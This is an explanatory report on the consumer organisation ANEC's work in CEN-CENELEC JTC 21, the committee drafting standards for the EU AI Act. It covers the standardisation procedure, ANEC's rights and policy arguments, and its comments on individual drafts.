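# ANEC's participation in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee drafting standards for the EU AI Act

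## ANEC, JTC 21 and the standards the Commission requested

ANEC, a Brussels association, represents consumers in the organisations that write Europe's technical standards. Since 2021 its experts have taken part in JTC 21, the Joint Technical Committee on Artificial Intelligence. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, set up the committee, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. The voting members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries: the 27 EU states, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Turkey, Serbia and North Macedonia.

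JTC 21 matters to consumers because of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act's main product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment, education and credit assessment. Providers must manage these systems' risks, govern their training data and make human oversight possible, but the Act leaves open much of how to do this. While legislators were still debating the text, ANEC gave the example of "unwanted bias", which the proposal did not define, so the standards bodies would have to define it. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators writing "essential requirements" and standards bodies supplying the technical detail.

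### From a request to a legal effect

A standard gains special legal force through a procedure that begins and ends with the European Commission, not when its drafters finish it. The Commission described the steps in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025.

The Commission consults stakeholder organisations, including ANEC, before issuing a standardisation request, a formal decision asking the standards bodies to write standards on named subjects by a set date. CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse the request. A European standard that they adopt on such a request, for the application of EU legislation, is a harmonised standard. According to the recitals of Regulation 1025/2012, the law behind this system, essential requirements should be precise so that the standards bodies do not misinterpret them (European Union, 2012).

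Working groups of individual experts then draft the standard. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), national members appoint these experts. Organisations with observer status in the parent committee may also appoint experts, which is how ANEC takes part in the drafting. The full committee, made up of national delegations, then considers whether the draft is ready. Its chair must seek unanimity and, failing that, consensus. If neither is possible, a majority of the national members can decide, but the committee must record any sustained opposition, including from a partner organisation such as ANEC.

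Once the committee approves a draft, it goes to enquiry, a period of twelve weeks, extendable by four, in which the national members collect public comments and vote. The committee has to decide what to do about each comment. If the vote is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes, the general rules allow it to skip the formal vote and publish. Otherwise it prepares a final text for the formal vote, which lasts eight weeks. By then the committee can correct only obvious editorial errors, though in exceptional cases it can make limited technical repairs with the approval of the Technical Board, the body that supervises all the committees. It leaves all other comments for the standard's next review.

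In CEN, approval requires 55 per cent of the votes cast, and the countries voting in favour must have 65 per cent of the combined population of the countries that voted. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for a core class it calls "Blue-type" members. If the two results differ, the Blue-type result decides.

After a standard is published, the Commission assesses it against the law and its own request. For the AI Act, it has chosen to use staff from its AI Office and Joint Research Centre instead of the outside consultants it has used in other fields. They use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC to check, for instance, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether another tester could reproduce the tests. In February 2025 they tried this on all the AI drafts that existed at the time and found problems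 with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU. The Commission regards a harmonised standard as part of EU law only from this point. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, so authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's public guidance describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts a system's conformity has to disprove it. Providers may still comply by other means, but the presumption gives them a strong reason to use the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw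 the reference. Regulation 1025/2012 gives consumer organisations no equivalent power to object.

### The two requests

The Commission has sent CEN and CENELEC two requests on AI. It adopted the first, Implementing Decision C(2023)3215 (M/593), on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. Because there was no Act to refer to yet, the Commission asked for European standards "in support of Union policy on artificial intelligence" rather than harmonised standards. ANEC objected to the early timing.

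On 23 June 2025 the Commission adopted C(2025)3871, or M/613. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals the 2023 decision, both in its title and in Article 4, and replaces it. It is often called an amendment, and the Commission itself wrote of "an amended version" in its reply to the Ombudsman. Despite the repeal, the Commission kept the list of subjects. It brought the detailed requirements into line with the final Act and now asked for harmonised standards. Because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, it also set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the decision. ANEC supported the new request but warned that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

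The request covers ten subjects, each tied to a provision of the AI Act.

| Subject | AI Act | What the standard has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | A continuous process across the system's whole lifecycle |
| Data quality and governance | Article 10 | The governance and quality of the datasets used to build the system |
| Logging | Article 12 | Record-keeping through the system's logs |
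| Transparency | Article 13 | Information for deployers, the organisations that use the system |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | How people can supervise the system |
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) | How providers select, declare, measure and validate accuracy metrics |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) | Resilience to errors and faults |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Resilience to attack |
| Quality management | Article 17 | The provider's internal system, including monitoring after sale |
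| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Procedures for checks by the provider and by outside assessors |

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, in the other standards, mainly the one on quality management, rather than in a separate one.

Some of the general conditions bear directly on ANEC's work. The standards must help to eliminate or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. They must also report to the Commission every three months, and explain in those reports how they have made it possible for societal stakeholders to participate effectively. (The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives the interval as six months, but the 2025 decision is clear on the point.)

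Providers do not yet have to meet the requirements that these standards support. Most of the high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems built into products already covered by EU safety legislation. The postponement gives JTC 21 more time, but the Commission's 2025 request, as adopted, expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first of those dates.

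### What ANEC may do in the committee

ANEC's full name is the European Association for the Coordination of Consumer Representation in Standardisation. Its role is based on Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012, which sets out criteria for four stakeholder organisations. This annex is unrelated to the AI Act's Annex III, which lists stand-alone high-risk uses. ANEC represents consumers, and the other three organisations are Small Business Standards (SBS), the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The case for including them at European level is that national committees often lack people to represent these interests. CEN-CENELEC's own *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* describes national expertise in representing societal interests and small firms as "often weak or absent".

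The EU pays for much of this work. ANEC receives an average operating grant of 1.37 million euros a year, compared with 833,000 for ECOS and 366,000 for ETUC, while SBS receives 1.65 million in grants for specific projects. ANEC's grant has to cover all its standardisation work, including phone chargers, the volume of music players and digital identity wallets, so only a fraction goes to AI.

ANEC is a partner organisation with additional rights in CEN and CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC Guide 25, *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021), sets out the rules. An ordinary partner, such as a trade association, needs the Technical Board's approval for each committee it wants to follow, but ANEC may join any technical committee and its working groups "without any restriction". It is an observer in the committee, while its representatives in the working groups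 propose and debate text like the other experts. ANEC cannot vote at any stage, but it sees the working documents and can comment during enquiry and, unlike other partners, during the formal vote.

The Annex III organisations have not always sought voting rights. In comments on a governance review (ETUC, 2024), they asked for the title of "Associate member" and specified that it would carry no vote. They wanted the title partly for use in ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, where few people know what an Annex III organisation is.

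CEN and CENELEC gave ANEC, ECOS and ETUC the right to submit an Opinion from January 2017 and extended it to SBS in 2024. During an enquiry or a formal vote, ANEC can file an Opinion stating whether it regards the draft favourably. Every voter can see the Opinion while the ballot is open, when the rules forbid formal discussion of the document in official meetings. The standards bodies then attach the Opinion to the results.

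An unfavourable Opinion creates only limited duties for the committee. At enquiry, the committee must consider it together with the comments and then decides what to do. At the formal vote, it must consider the Opinion at the first opportunity, in most cases its next meeting. It does not have to change the text, delay publication or persuade ANEC. The Opinion does not count in the ballot, and at the formal vote it arrives when the text can hardly change. ANEC therefore has its best chance of altering a draft earlier, through its experts in the working groups and its comments at enquiry. If a committee skips the formal vote, ANEC loses its second chance to file an Opinion. ETUC, which has the same right, described it as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth" in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of training slides for committee officers.

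ANEC may also appeal against JTC 21's work, because Guide 25 gives partner organisations that right only for technical bodies to which they have contributed, and ANEC has contributed to JTC 21. An appeal has more procedural weight than an Opinion, because the Technical Board does not have to note the approval of a standard after a positive vote if somebody has lodged an appeal.

A case from another field gives some idea of the effect an unfavourable view from ANEC can have. In 2023 CEN and CENELEC put three draft cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment, including toys and wearables, to enquiry. By ANEC's account, it declined to support them, and the drafts failed. It declined again at the formal vote in 2024, finding the requirements too high-level and the test method unclear, but this time the members approved them. The consultant who assessed the standards for the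 Commission then gave a negative assessment with similar criticisms, including the lack of risk assessment. In January 2025 the Commission cited the standards with restrictions, so that parts of them give no presumption of conformity. ANEC's account does not establish whether the consultant drew on its objections or reached similar ones independently.

### How ANEC came to JTC 21

ANEC worked on AI policy before JTC 21 existed. In November 2018 the Commission appointed Chiara Giovannini, ANEC's deputy secretary-general, to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 52 people from universities, industry and civil society that later wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The next month CEN and CENELEC created a Focus Group to plan European AI standards, and ANEC acted as the liaison between it and the expert group. The Focus Group's road map, which ANEC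 contributed to and backed in August 2020, recommended a joint technical committee. In February 2021 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to create one. ANEC says it joined the committee in April 2021, though the Commission dates the committee's establishment to June 2021.

ANEC first joined the strategic advisory group and Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, with support from the European AI Fund, a pool of money from private foundations. It later joined Working Groups 2 and 3, on operational and engineering aspects. Working Group 2 drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which arguably makes it the most important group for a consumer organisation. ANEC was entitled to a seat there from the outset, but took it only after the Mercator Foundation, a private German foundation, agreed in 2022 to fund a joint project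 with BEUC, the European consumer organisation. ANEC did not have to pay for the right to attend, but it needed money for experts who could follow years of technical meetings.

The Mercator project ended in June 2024, and ANEC stayed on in both groups. It joined Working Group 5, on cybersecurity, the same year. The Commission told the Ombudsman that ANEC was "very active" and had experts in all the working groups. It said ECOS, by contrast, appeared to be monitoring the work without taking part in the technical discussions.

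A grant from the European AI & Society Fund also paid for an ANEC task force of nine consumer experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They held their kick-off meeting in Brussels on 28 and 29 April 2025, received training in AI standardisation and met officials from the AI Office. Part of their job is to influence how their countries vote on European drafts. Each country's standards body runs a mirror committee that settles the national position, and a consumer expert who sits on it can influence the vote. ETUC has pointed out that this route would require 34 experts, one for each national membership; ANEC's task force covers eight countries.

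In 2025 ANEC also became co-chair of JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC has chaired since the group began in January 2023. The group publishes a newsletter on AI standardisation and tries to bring new participants into the committee. ANEC has drafted proposals for the group on including civil society, with performance indicators to track whether participation improves.

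## ANEC's case: what standards should not decide, and who should write them

ANEC helps write the AI standards, but it believes standards bodies should not settle some of the questions those standards deal with. It published its view of the AI Act proposal in December 2021 as *The role of standards in meeting consumer needs and expectations of AI*. Since then, often with BEUC, it has also criticised how the EU requests, checks and pays for standards.

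### Technical detail and political choice

ANEC argues that standards suit technical matters and that fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, are hard to turn into technical requirements. When it called for limits on the sound level of personal music players in 2009, the level could be measured in decibels, but there is no agreed unit for measuring discrimination. In 2020 ANEC supported a draft standard on data protection by design at the enquiry stage, but it had similar doubts about a standard that would give a presumption of conformity with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

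The AI Act proposal gave ANEC a clearer case. ANEC and BEUC's *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) points to Article 10, which required providers to examine their data "in view of possible biases" without defining bias, and Article 13, which required systems to be "sufficiently transparent" without further detail. ANEC wanted the Commission to keep data bias out of the standardisation request, but in 2023 the Commission requested procedures to detect and address biases.

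An invented example shows what a committee has to choose when it defines bias. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, 100 people from each of two groups apply, and somebody knows which applicants would repay.

| Illustration (invented figures) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Loans approved | 50 | 25 |
| Loans approved for people who would repay | 48 | 24 |
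| Approval rate among all applicants | 50% | 25% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |

One common fairness measure, demographic parity, compares approval rates among all applicants. On this measure the system is heavily biased, because group A's rate is twice group B's. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates among the people who would repay, and on this one the system shows no bias. Removing the bias on the first measure can create bias on the second. If the bank cut group A's approvals to 25 to match group B's, it would approve at most 25 of the 60 people in group A who would repay, or 42 per cent, against 80 per cent in group B.

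Either measure is defensible. Somebody who thinks that group B's lower repayment rate comes from past disadvantage may prefer the first, while somebody who thinks that equally reliable borrowers should have equal chances may prefer the second. The committee would also have to decide how large a gap to allow. Approval rates of 50 and 42 per cent would pass if the limit were ten percentage points but fail if it were five. ANEC argues that legislators should make such choices.

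Engineers can still specify how many cases a test needs, or how to estimate repayment among rejected applicants, who never get the chance to repay. The German standards body, DIN, makes roughly this distinction in its rules, which say that standards must not define ethical values, "only their technical implementation", and mention AI as an example. ANEC wants a similar limit in EU law.

The main objection to ANEC's position is that a law without technical detail leaves providers to decide for themselves. In the example, the system's supplier could choose to report the second measure. A committee would make the choice once for everyone, after a public enquiry and with ANEC taking part. The adopted Act has not removed this problem, because it does not set a fairness measure or a tolerance. Legislators did narrow the clause in Article 10 to biases that are likely to affect health and safety,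 harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and they required providers to take measures against these biases.

A standard could let each provider choose a measure of bias and justify it, instead of prescribing one. Two providers could then draw opposite conclusions from the same figures and both benefit from the presumption of conformity. ANEC has objected to this in the work on cybersecurity for radio equipment, where it complained that conditions beginning with "unless" left manufacturers too much freedom and asked for precise technical instructions. It wants detailed standards, but wants legislators to make the value judgements first. They have not made those judgements on bias, and ANEC's principle gives a committee little guidance on what to write in the meantime.

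### Use that a provider can foresee

ANEC also wanted the requirements to cover reasonably foreseeable use, not only the use the provider intends. The provider writes the statement of intended purpose, so if its duties depended on that statement alone, it could reduce them by describing the purpose narrowly. The idea of covering foreseeable use comes from product safety, where a manufacturer must consider how people will actually use a product. ANEC had already supported it for the Radio Equipment Directive, which requires manufacturers to take foreseeable use into account when they assess conformity.

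*The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (Micklitz, 2023) also takes up the question, discussing intended use, foreseeable use and misuse in a chapter on the "conceptual deficits" of the EU's digital legislation. ANEC and BEUC commissioned the study from Hans-W. Micklitz, a law professor at the European University Institute in Florence.

The adopted Act includes part of what ANEC wanted. Under Article 9, providers must evaluate the risks of a high-risk system in its intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers must also tell deployers about the risks from such misuse, and human oversight must aim to reduce them. These provisions were already in the 2021 proposal, so they are not evidence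 of ANEC's influence.

Other parts of the Act still depend on the intended purpose. Article 10 requires datasets to be relevant and sufficiently representative for that purpose. The purpose also largely determines whether a stand-alone system counts as high-risk. A general writing assistant does not become high-risk just because its developer could foresee that some managers would use it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, an employer who repurposes it in this way can take on the provider's duties instead. This limit is practical, because a developer can hardly collect representative data for every use its customers might find. But the employer may know far less than the developer about how the system works, and the job applicant depends on the employer to carry out those duties properly.

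### European values and international standards

Under the Vienna Agreement, CEN can leave the drafting of a European standard to ISO and adopt the result. The Frankfurt Agreement lets CENELEC do the same with IEC. ANEC and BEUC report that identical copies of ISO documents make up more than 34 per cent of CEN's catalogue, and that identical copies of IEC documents make up 74 per cent of CENELEC's.

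International bodies also draft many harmonised standards. In CENELEC, 721 harmonised standards were identical to IEC publications, 194 were based on IEC publications and 399 had no reference to one. ANEC and BEUC conclude that IEC drafted "the vast majority", but by their figures the identical standards make up 55 per cent, or 70 per cent with those based on IEC publications. ISO drafted a little more than a quarter of CEN's harmonised standards.

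ANEC's objection is partly about values. An international committee has no duty to apply the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, yet its text can give a presumption of conformity with EU law. ANEC is also concerned about who takes part. In its reply to the Commission's call for evidence on revising the Standardisation Regulation, ANEC (2025) said that consensus-building and stakeholder inclusion in other countries often fall short of the European system, and that it lacked the resources to work systematically in ISO and IEC. Its rights in CEN and CENELEC give it much less influence over a text that an international committee has already negotiated.

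ANEC accepts a role for international standards, but it wants the Commission to have the right to decide, in each standardisation request, whether the work may go to ISO or IEC. ANEC and BEUC also proposed, as a condition, that the Annex III organisations automatically get a place in the international committee. European bodies could still adopt an international standard after reviewing it and, if necessary, writing a European version.

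The argument for "international first" is mainly about trade. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards, and a company that sells AI systems in several markets would prefer to follow one standard. Starting from an existing text can also save years. It saves less time if the text does not fit the law, and the Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, does not fit the Act.

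### A request before the law

ANEC objected that the first request came before legislators had agreed on the Act. Once committees have started drafting from a proposal, every change to it disrupts their work, which gives legislators a reason to leave the text alone. ANEC believes the law should come first and the request should follow from it. In an undated leaflet on the reform, ANEC asks for requests that are clear, complete and implementable before any drafting begins.

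However, waiting for the Act to enter into force would have delayed the work by more than a year, and the standards were late even though work began early. The early start also let the committee find problems while there was still time to adjust the request.

It is difficult to show that the early request constrained anyone. Negotiators agreed on the Act's final wording in December 2023, seven months after the request, and the clause on bias was longer than in the proposal. But they left bias undefined, and the Commission's second request covered the same ten subjects as the first. These last two facts fit ANEC's account, but legislators may also have left the details to standards because EU product law has worked that way for decades.

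### Should the Act wait for its standards?

By 2025 the standards were so late that the Commission considered postponing the Act's high-risk obligations. ANEC (2025) opposed this in its September reply to the call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus, the package that brought the postponement. It argued that harmonised standards are voluntary, so legal duties cannot depend on them. It added that the risks to consumers already existed and that companies were used to working under rules while standards evolved. It also argued that delaying the Act because of late standards would show that technical processes can stall a law.

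ANEC attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, inefficient management, and "a lack of understanding and awareness as well as obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and how to draft them. It named nobody and gave no examples, so outsiders cannot check the charge of obfuscation.

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause in an open letter. The argument for delay based on missing standards is that a provider can know it must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" without knowing which level an authority will accept. Without a cited standard, the provider has no presumption of conformity and has to build its own case, at the risk of a fine. It may then have to redo the work when the standard appears. Small firms are likely to suffer most because they have fewer lawyers and engineers to interpret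 the Act. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it also pointed to the missing standards and the cost of complying without them.

ANEC's position here is in tension with its first argument. In 2024, ANEC and BEUC wrote that many of the Act's requirements were "vaguely drafted" and left the standards bodies a very large margin of interpretation. In 2025, ANEC wrote that the Act set out clear principles and obligations on which companies could already act. The two claims are partly compatible, because a provider can keep logs, document its data and set up a risk management process without knowing which fairness measure a committee will choose. But it is much harder to tell whether the provider has done enough, which matters once authorities can impose penalties.

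ANEC lost on the postponement, as the legislators sided with those who wanted a delay. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the obligations to the availability of standards and other support, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and Council dropped the link and made those dates fixed, so the obligations will apply even if the standards are late again. Under the Commission's version, anyone who wanted a later start would have had a reason to slow the drafting, at least until the final deadline.

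### Reforming the system

ANEC's proposals for reform grew out of the study by Micklitz, which the Mercator Foundation funded. Micklitz interviewed people from the Commission, the standards bodies, business and consumer groups, and says that the study gives his personal opinion, not ANEC's or BEUC's. He assumes that there is no viable alternative to standards for AI and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise, but he criticises the EU for applying a method designed for industrial products to digital ones without questioning it. In the AI Act proposal he found consumer protection "missing" and fundamental rights "omnipresent but underdeveloped".

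Micklitz set out three options: changing nothing, amending Regulation 1025/2012, or amending the digital laws themselves. He also drafted an amended regulation, which he called a Standardisation Governance Act. In January 2024, ANEC and BEUC adopted the name and recommended that harmonised standards not be allowed to define or interpret ethical values or Charter rights, or to deal with religion, ideology or the domain of employers and trade unions. They also recommended that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, check before any proposal whether standards suited the field and whether the planned law was precise enough.

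The two organisations also wanted to replace the outside consultants who assess standards for the Commission. A Commission report covering 2016 to 2020 found that only 27.58 per cent of these assessments were positive. ANEC and BEUC proposed a Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission, with experts in law, sociology and accessibility as well as technology. The board would publish its assessments and examine how a committee had worked, so that it could reject a draft if one company had dominated the discussion. For AI, the Commission has since partly adopted this approach by using its own staff for the assessments.

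To strengthen civil society, ANEC and BEUC asked for free participation in national standards bodies and a publicly funded consumer organisation in each country. They also wanted the European stakeholder organisations to have the right to chair technical committees, and the Commission to be able to name further civil society groups in each standardisation request. In July 2025 ANEC added that the regulation should require participation to be judged by its results, because the current text only obliges the standards bodies to make an effort. It also wanted the law to name the Annex III organisations as recipients of EU funding. ANEC said its own EU funding was about 400,000 euros lower in real terms than in 2007, although its workload had grown. Even with outside grants, it found it difficult, "if not impossible", to engage in JTC 21 as effectively as multinational companies.

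The Commission had different priorities. In EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a record of a March hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee, a Commission official describes the reform as a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the EU's plan for economic competitiveness. The Commission presented its proposal on 6 October 2026, and EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main measures. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article by a Greek open-technology organisation, adds that standards organisations would have to publish a list of the stakeholders who helped develop each standard.

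| Subject | ANEC's demand | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the reform | Targeted amendments to the existing regulation | A new regulation that repeals the existing one |
| Speed | Timely standards, without weaker participation | Clearer deadlines; average time cut from six years to four |
| Alternatives to full standards | A last resort, with full stakeholder involvement | Common specifications as a fallback; interim documents; wider use of external specifications |
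| Participation | A duty to achieve results; stable funding | Stronger duties on European and national bodies; published lists of participants |
| International work | The Commission decides when ISO or IEC may draft | Stronger EU coordination in international standardisation |
| Access to the text | Free access in 2024; later, controlled read-only access in all EU languages | Free access through dedicated repositories |

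The two sides are closest on access. Standards are under copyright, and ANEC and BEUC had complained that a committee could not circulate a draft to outside groups for comment. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public must be able to see harmonised standards, and the Commission now wants to write this into the regulation. Publishing the names of participants would also help ANEC show who dominates a committee. The European Ombudsman pressed the Commission on openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

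Speed is the most likely source of conflict. ANEC pointed out in 2025 that the average of 6.1 years runs from the Commission's request to the citation of the standard, and that drafting itself takes only 3.2 years. If the Commission's target of four years covers the same period and drafting takes as long as before, the other steps have to fit into about ten months instead of nearly three years. Otherwise the committees will have to work faster, which is harder for an organisation with a few experts than for a company with a large standards department.

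The Commission also wants to let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work, and ΕΕΛΛΑΚ expects this to suit the software industry. This could be a problem for ANEC, because its right to join any committee comes from the rules of CEN and CENELEC and would not automatically apply elsewhere. Common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself, put a public authority in charge, as ANEC wants for political questions, but they also take the work out of the committees where ANEC has a seat. ANEC has asked that these specifications meet the same tests of democratic legitimacy, legal scrutiny and public interest representation.

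EUbusiness mentions neither a ban on standards that interpret fundamental rights nor a permanent assessment body among the measures, two of ANEC's oldest demands. Early in the year, before the proposal, ANEC (2026) still supported "focused amendments" that would strengthen the system without rebuilding it. The proposal instead repeals Regulation 1025/2012 outright, as Adach (2026) notes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. In early December, SBS and two business federations welcomed the proposal's objectives in the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) but called for stronger representation of small companies. Parliament and Council still have to examine the proposal, and Regulation 1025/2012 continues to govern ANEC's role until they adopt a new law.

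## What ANEC did on the drafts, and what changed

ANEC objected to JTC 21's plan for the standards before the committee had finished any of them. After the Commission's first request in May 2023, the committee drew up a work programme setting out which standards, including some from ISO and IEC, would cover the requested subjects. In August 2023 ANEC submitted negative comments on the draft programme because it could not tell how the committee had decided that the ISO/IEC standards met the request. It asked the committee to explain its reasons and to describe the measures that would keep the standards in line with EU law on fundamental rights and data protection.

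The committee sent the programme to the Commission in September. ANEC says that the final version partly reflected comments from ANEC and others, and that complaints followed about how Working Group 1, the strategic advisory group, and JTC 21 as a whole were functioning. It does not say which of its comments the committee accepted or who complained.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Commission's review

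The history of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, suggests that ANEC's question was reasonable. An organisation that follows this standard sets its own objectives for AI, assesses risks against criteria it has chosen, and reviews the results. Article 17 of the AI Act is more specific, requiring a provider's quality management system to include testing procedures, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents to the authorities.

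This helps to explain why the Commission found the standard unsuitable. According to the December 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which JTC 21's inclusiveness group reviews, the standard does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements. The February 2026 edition (ETUC, 2026) mentions in particular the requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate European standard, EN 18286, to support Article 17.

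The committee still put ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry, from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, so that CEN and CENELEC could adopt it directly as a European standard. They do not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act, so a company that followed it would gain no presumption of conformity. ANEC commented on the draft, but only the title of its submission is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether ANEC opposed the adoption or only asked for changes.

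The Commission has also influenced the drafts that JTC 21 wrote itself. According to the April edition of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the committee sent the Commission provisional versions of six standards in February 2025, including those on trustworthiness, risk management and cybersecurity. The Commission used them for its trial assessment and found problems. In November 2025 it confirmed that it would assess all the requested standards before they went to enquiry. In the radio equipment case, the negative assessment had come only after the members approved the standards. When the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft, the drafting team had to rewrite it extensively.

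### What ANEC's records show

Five of the seven "Digital Society" entries in ANEC's *List of comments 2026* (2026) concern JTC 21 drafts. The list gives titles and reference numbers without the texts, and JTC 21's ongoing projects are confidential. The list therefore shows that ANEC commented on these drafts, but not what it asked for or how the committee responded.

None of the AI entries in the list includes the number of a formal ANEC Opinion, though entries for other products often do, such as the one for an unfavourable Opinion on tumble dryers. ANEC may still have filed an Opinion on AI, because the numbering has three gaps and the latest dated entry is from 17 February 2026, before most of the AI drafts went to enquiry.

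The table lists ANEC's recorded submissions and the latest known stage of each draft. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, shows which standards were still in development. More recent dates come from national catalogues, including SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026) in Finland and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in Germany.

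| Draft | ANEC's recorded submissions | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft comments in 2025; comments on the change of scope in 2026 | Enquiry from 10 May to 9 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Comments and reconsideration requests on an earlier, broader draft | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Same submission as for logging | German draft listed for January 2027 |
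| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Same submission as for logging | German enquiry until 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5, accuracy and robustness | Comments on an earlier joint draft | German projects opened on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | None listed | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283, bias | None listed | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284, datasets | None listed | In development in July 2026 |
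| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | None listed | In development in July 2026 |
| EN 18286, quality management | Draft comments in 2025; comments on the change of scope in 2026 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Comments in 2026 | Enquiry closed on 12 February 2026 |

### Risk management

A provider following prEN 18228 would identify the hazards of its AI system, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

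ANEC's most specific claim of influence is on this subject. In December 2023 it campaigned for the proposal to start work on the standard and asked its members and partners to support the proposal in their countries. ANEC says it got the proposal to include consideration for "vulnerable people", risk management "covering the whole lifecycle", "long-term risks", and the use of water and energy. The proposal passed.

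Two of these points, the needs of vulnerable people and the entire lifecycle of the system, reappear in ETUC's February 2026 description of the draft. The description does not mention long-term risks, water or energy, although the draft itself may. JTC 21 is also preparing a separate standard on the environmental impact of AI.

The match on the lifecycle is weak evidence of ANEC's influence, because the 2021 proposal for the AI Act already required risk management throughout a system's lifecycle. ANEC went further than the proposal in asking for a reference to vulnerable people, since the proposal mentioned only children in this context. But the adopted Act requires providers to consider people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups, so JTC 21 would have had to address the subject even without ANEC. ANEC may still have put it on the committee's agenda earlier.

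In June 2025 ANEC published draft comments on the risk management and quality management standards, calling for stronger language on transparency, oversight and rights-based risk assessments. By the end of that year, the working group was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions on the risk management text. To save time, it had also set aside earlier contributions, which it planned to use in a separate catalogue of risks. The Luxembourg data sheet lists what appears to be this catalogue as a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. If any of ANEC's suggestions were among the contributions set aside, providers could ignore them and still claim to follow the standard.

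ANEC's 2026 submission on this draft concerned a change to the scope clause, which defines what the standard covers. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the committee was reviewing the scope to clarify which organisations the standard applied to. The version sent to enquiry is meant to help providers. The submission's title does not show whether ANEC supported this focus on providers or wanted to include other organisations, such as employers and banks that use AI systems.

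### Logging, transparency, oversight and accuracy

ANEC supported the proposal for an "AI trustworthiness framework", now the prEN 18229 series, and contributed to it through Working Group 4. The series covers the parts of the Act that affect consumers most directly. For example, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. If a system wrongly rejects a loan application, its logs may help show what happened.

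In June 2024 ANEC's expert Pete Eisenegger told the JTC 21 plenary in Bath, which more than 80 experts attended, that few contributors had direct experience of products on the market. ANEC wanted the standards to require care and diligence after a product goes on sale, including customer support, and thought progress on this was slow. It asked the committee to find people with the relevant experience. It also complained that the many meetings could make it harder to involve civil society.

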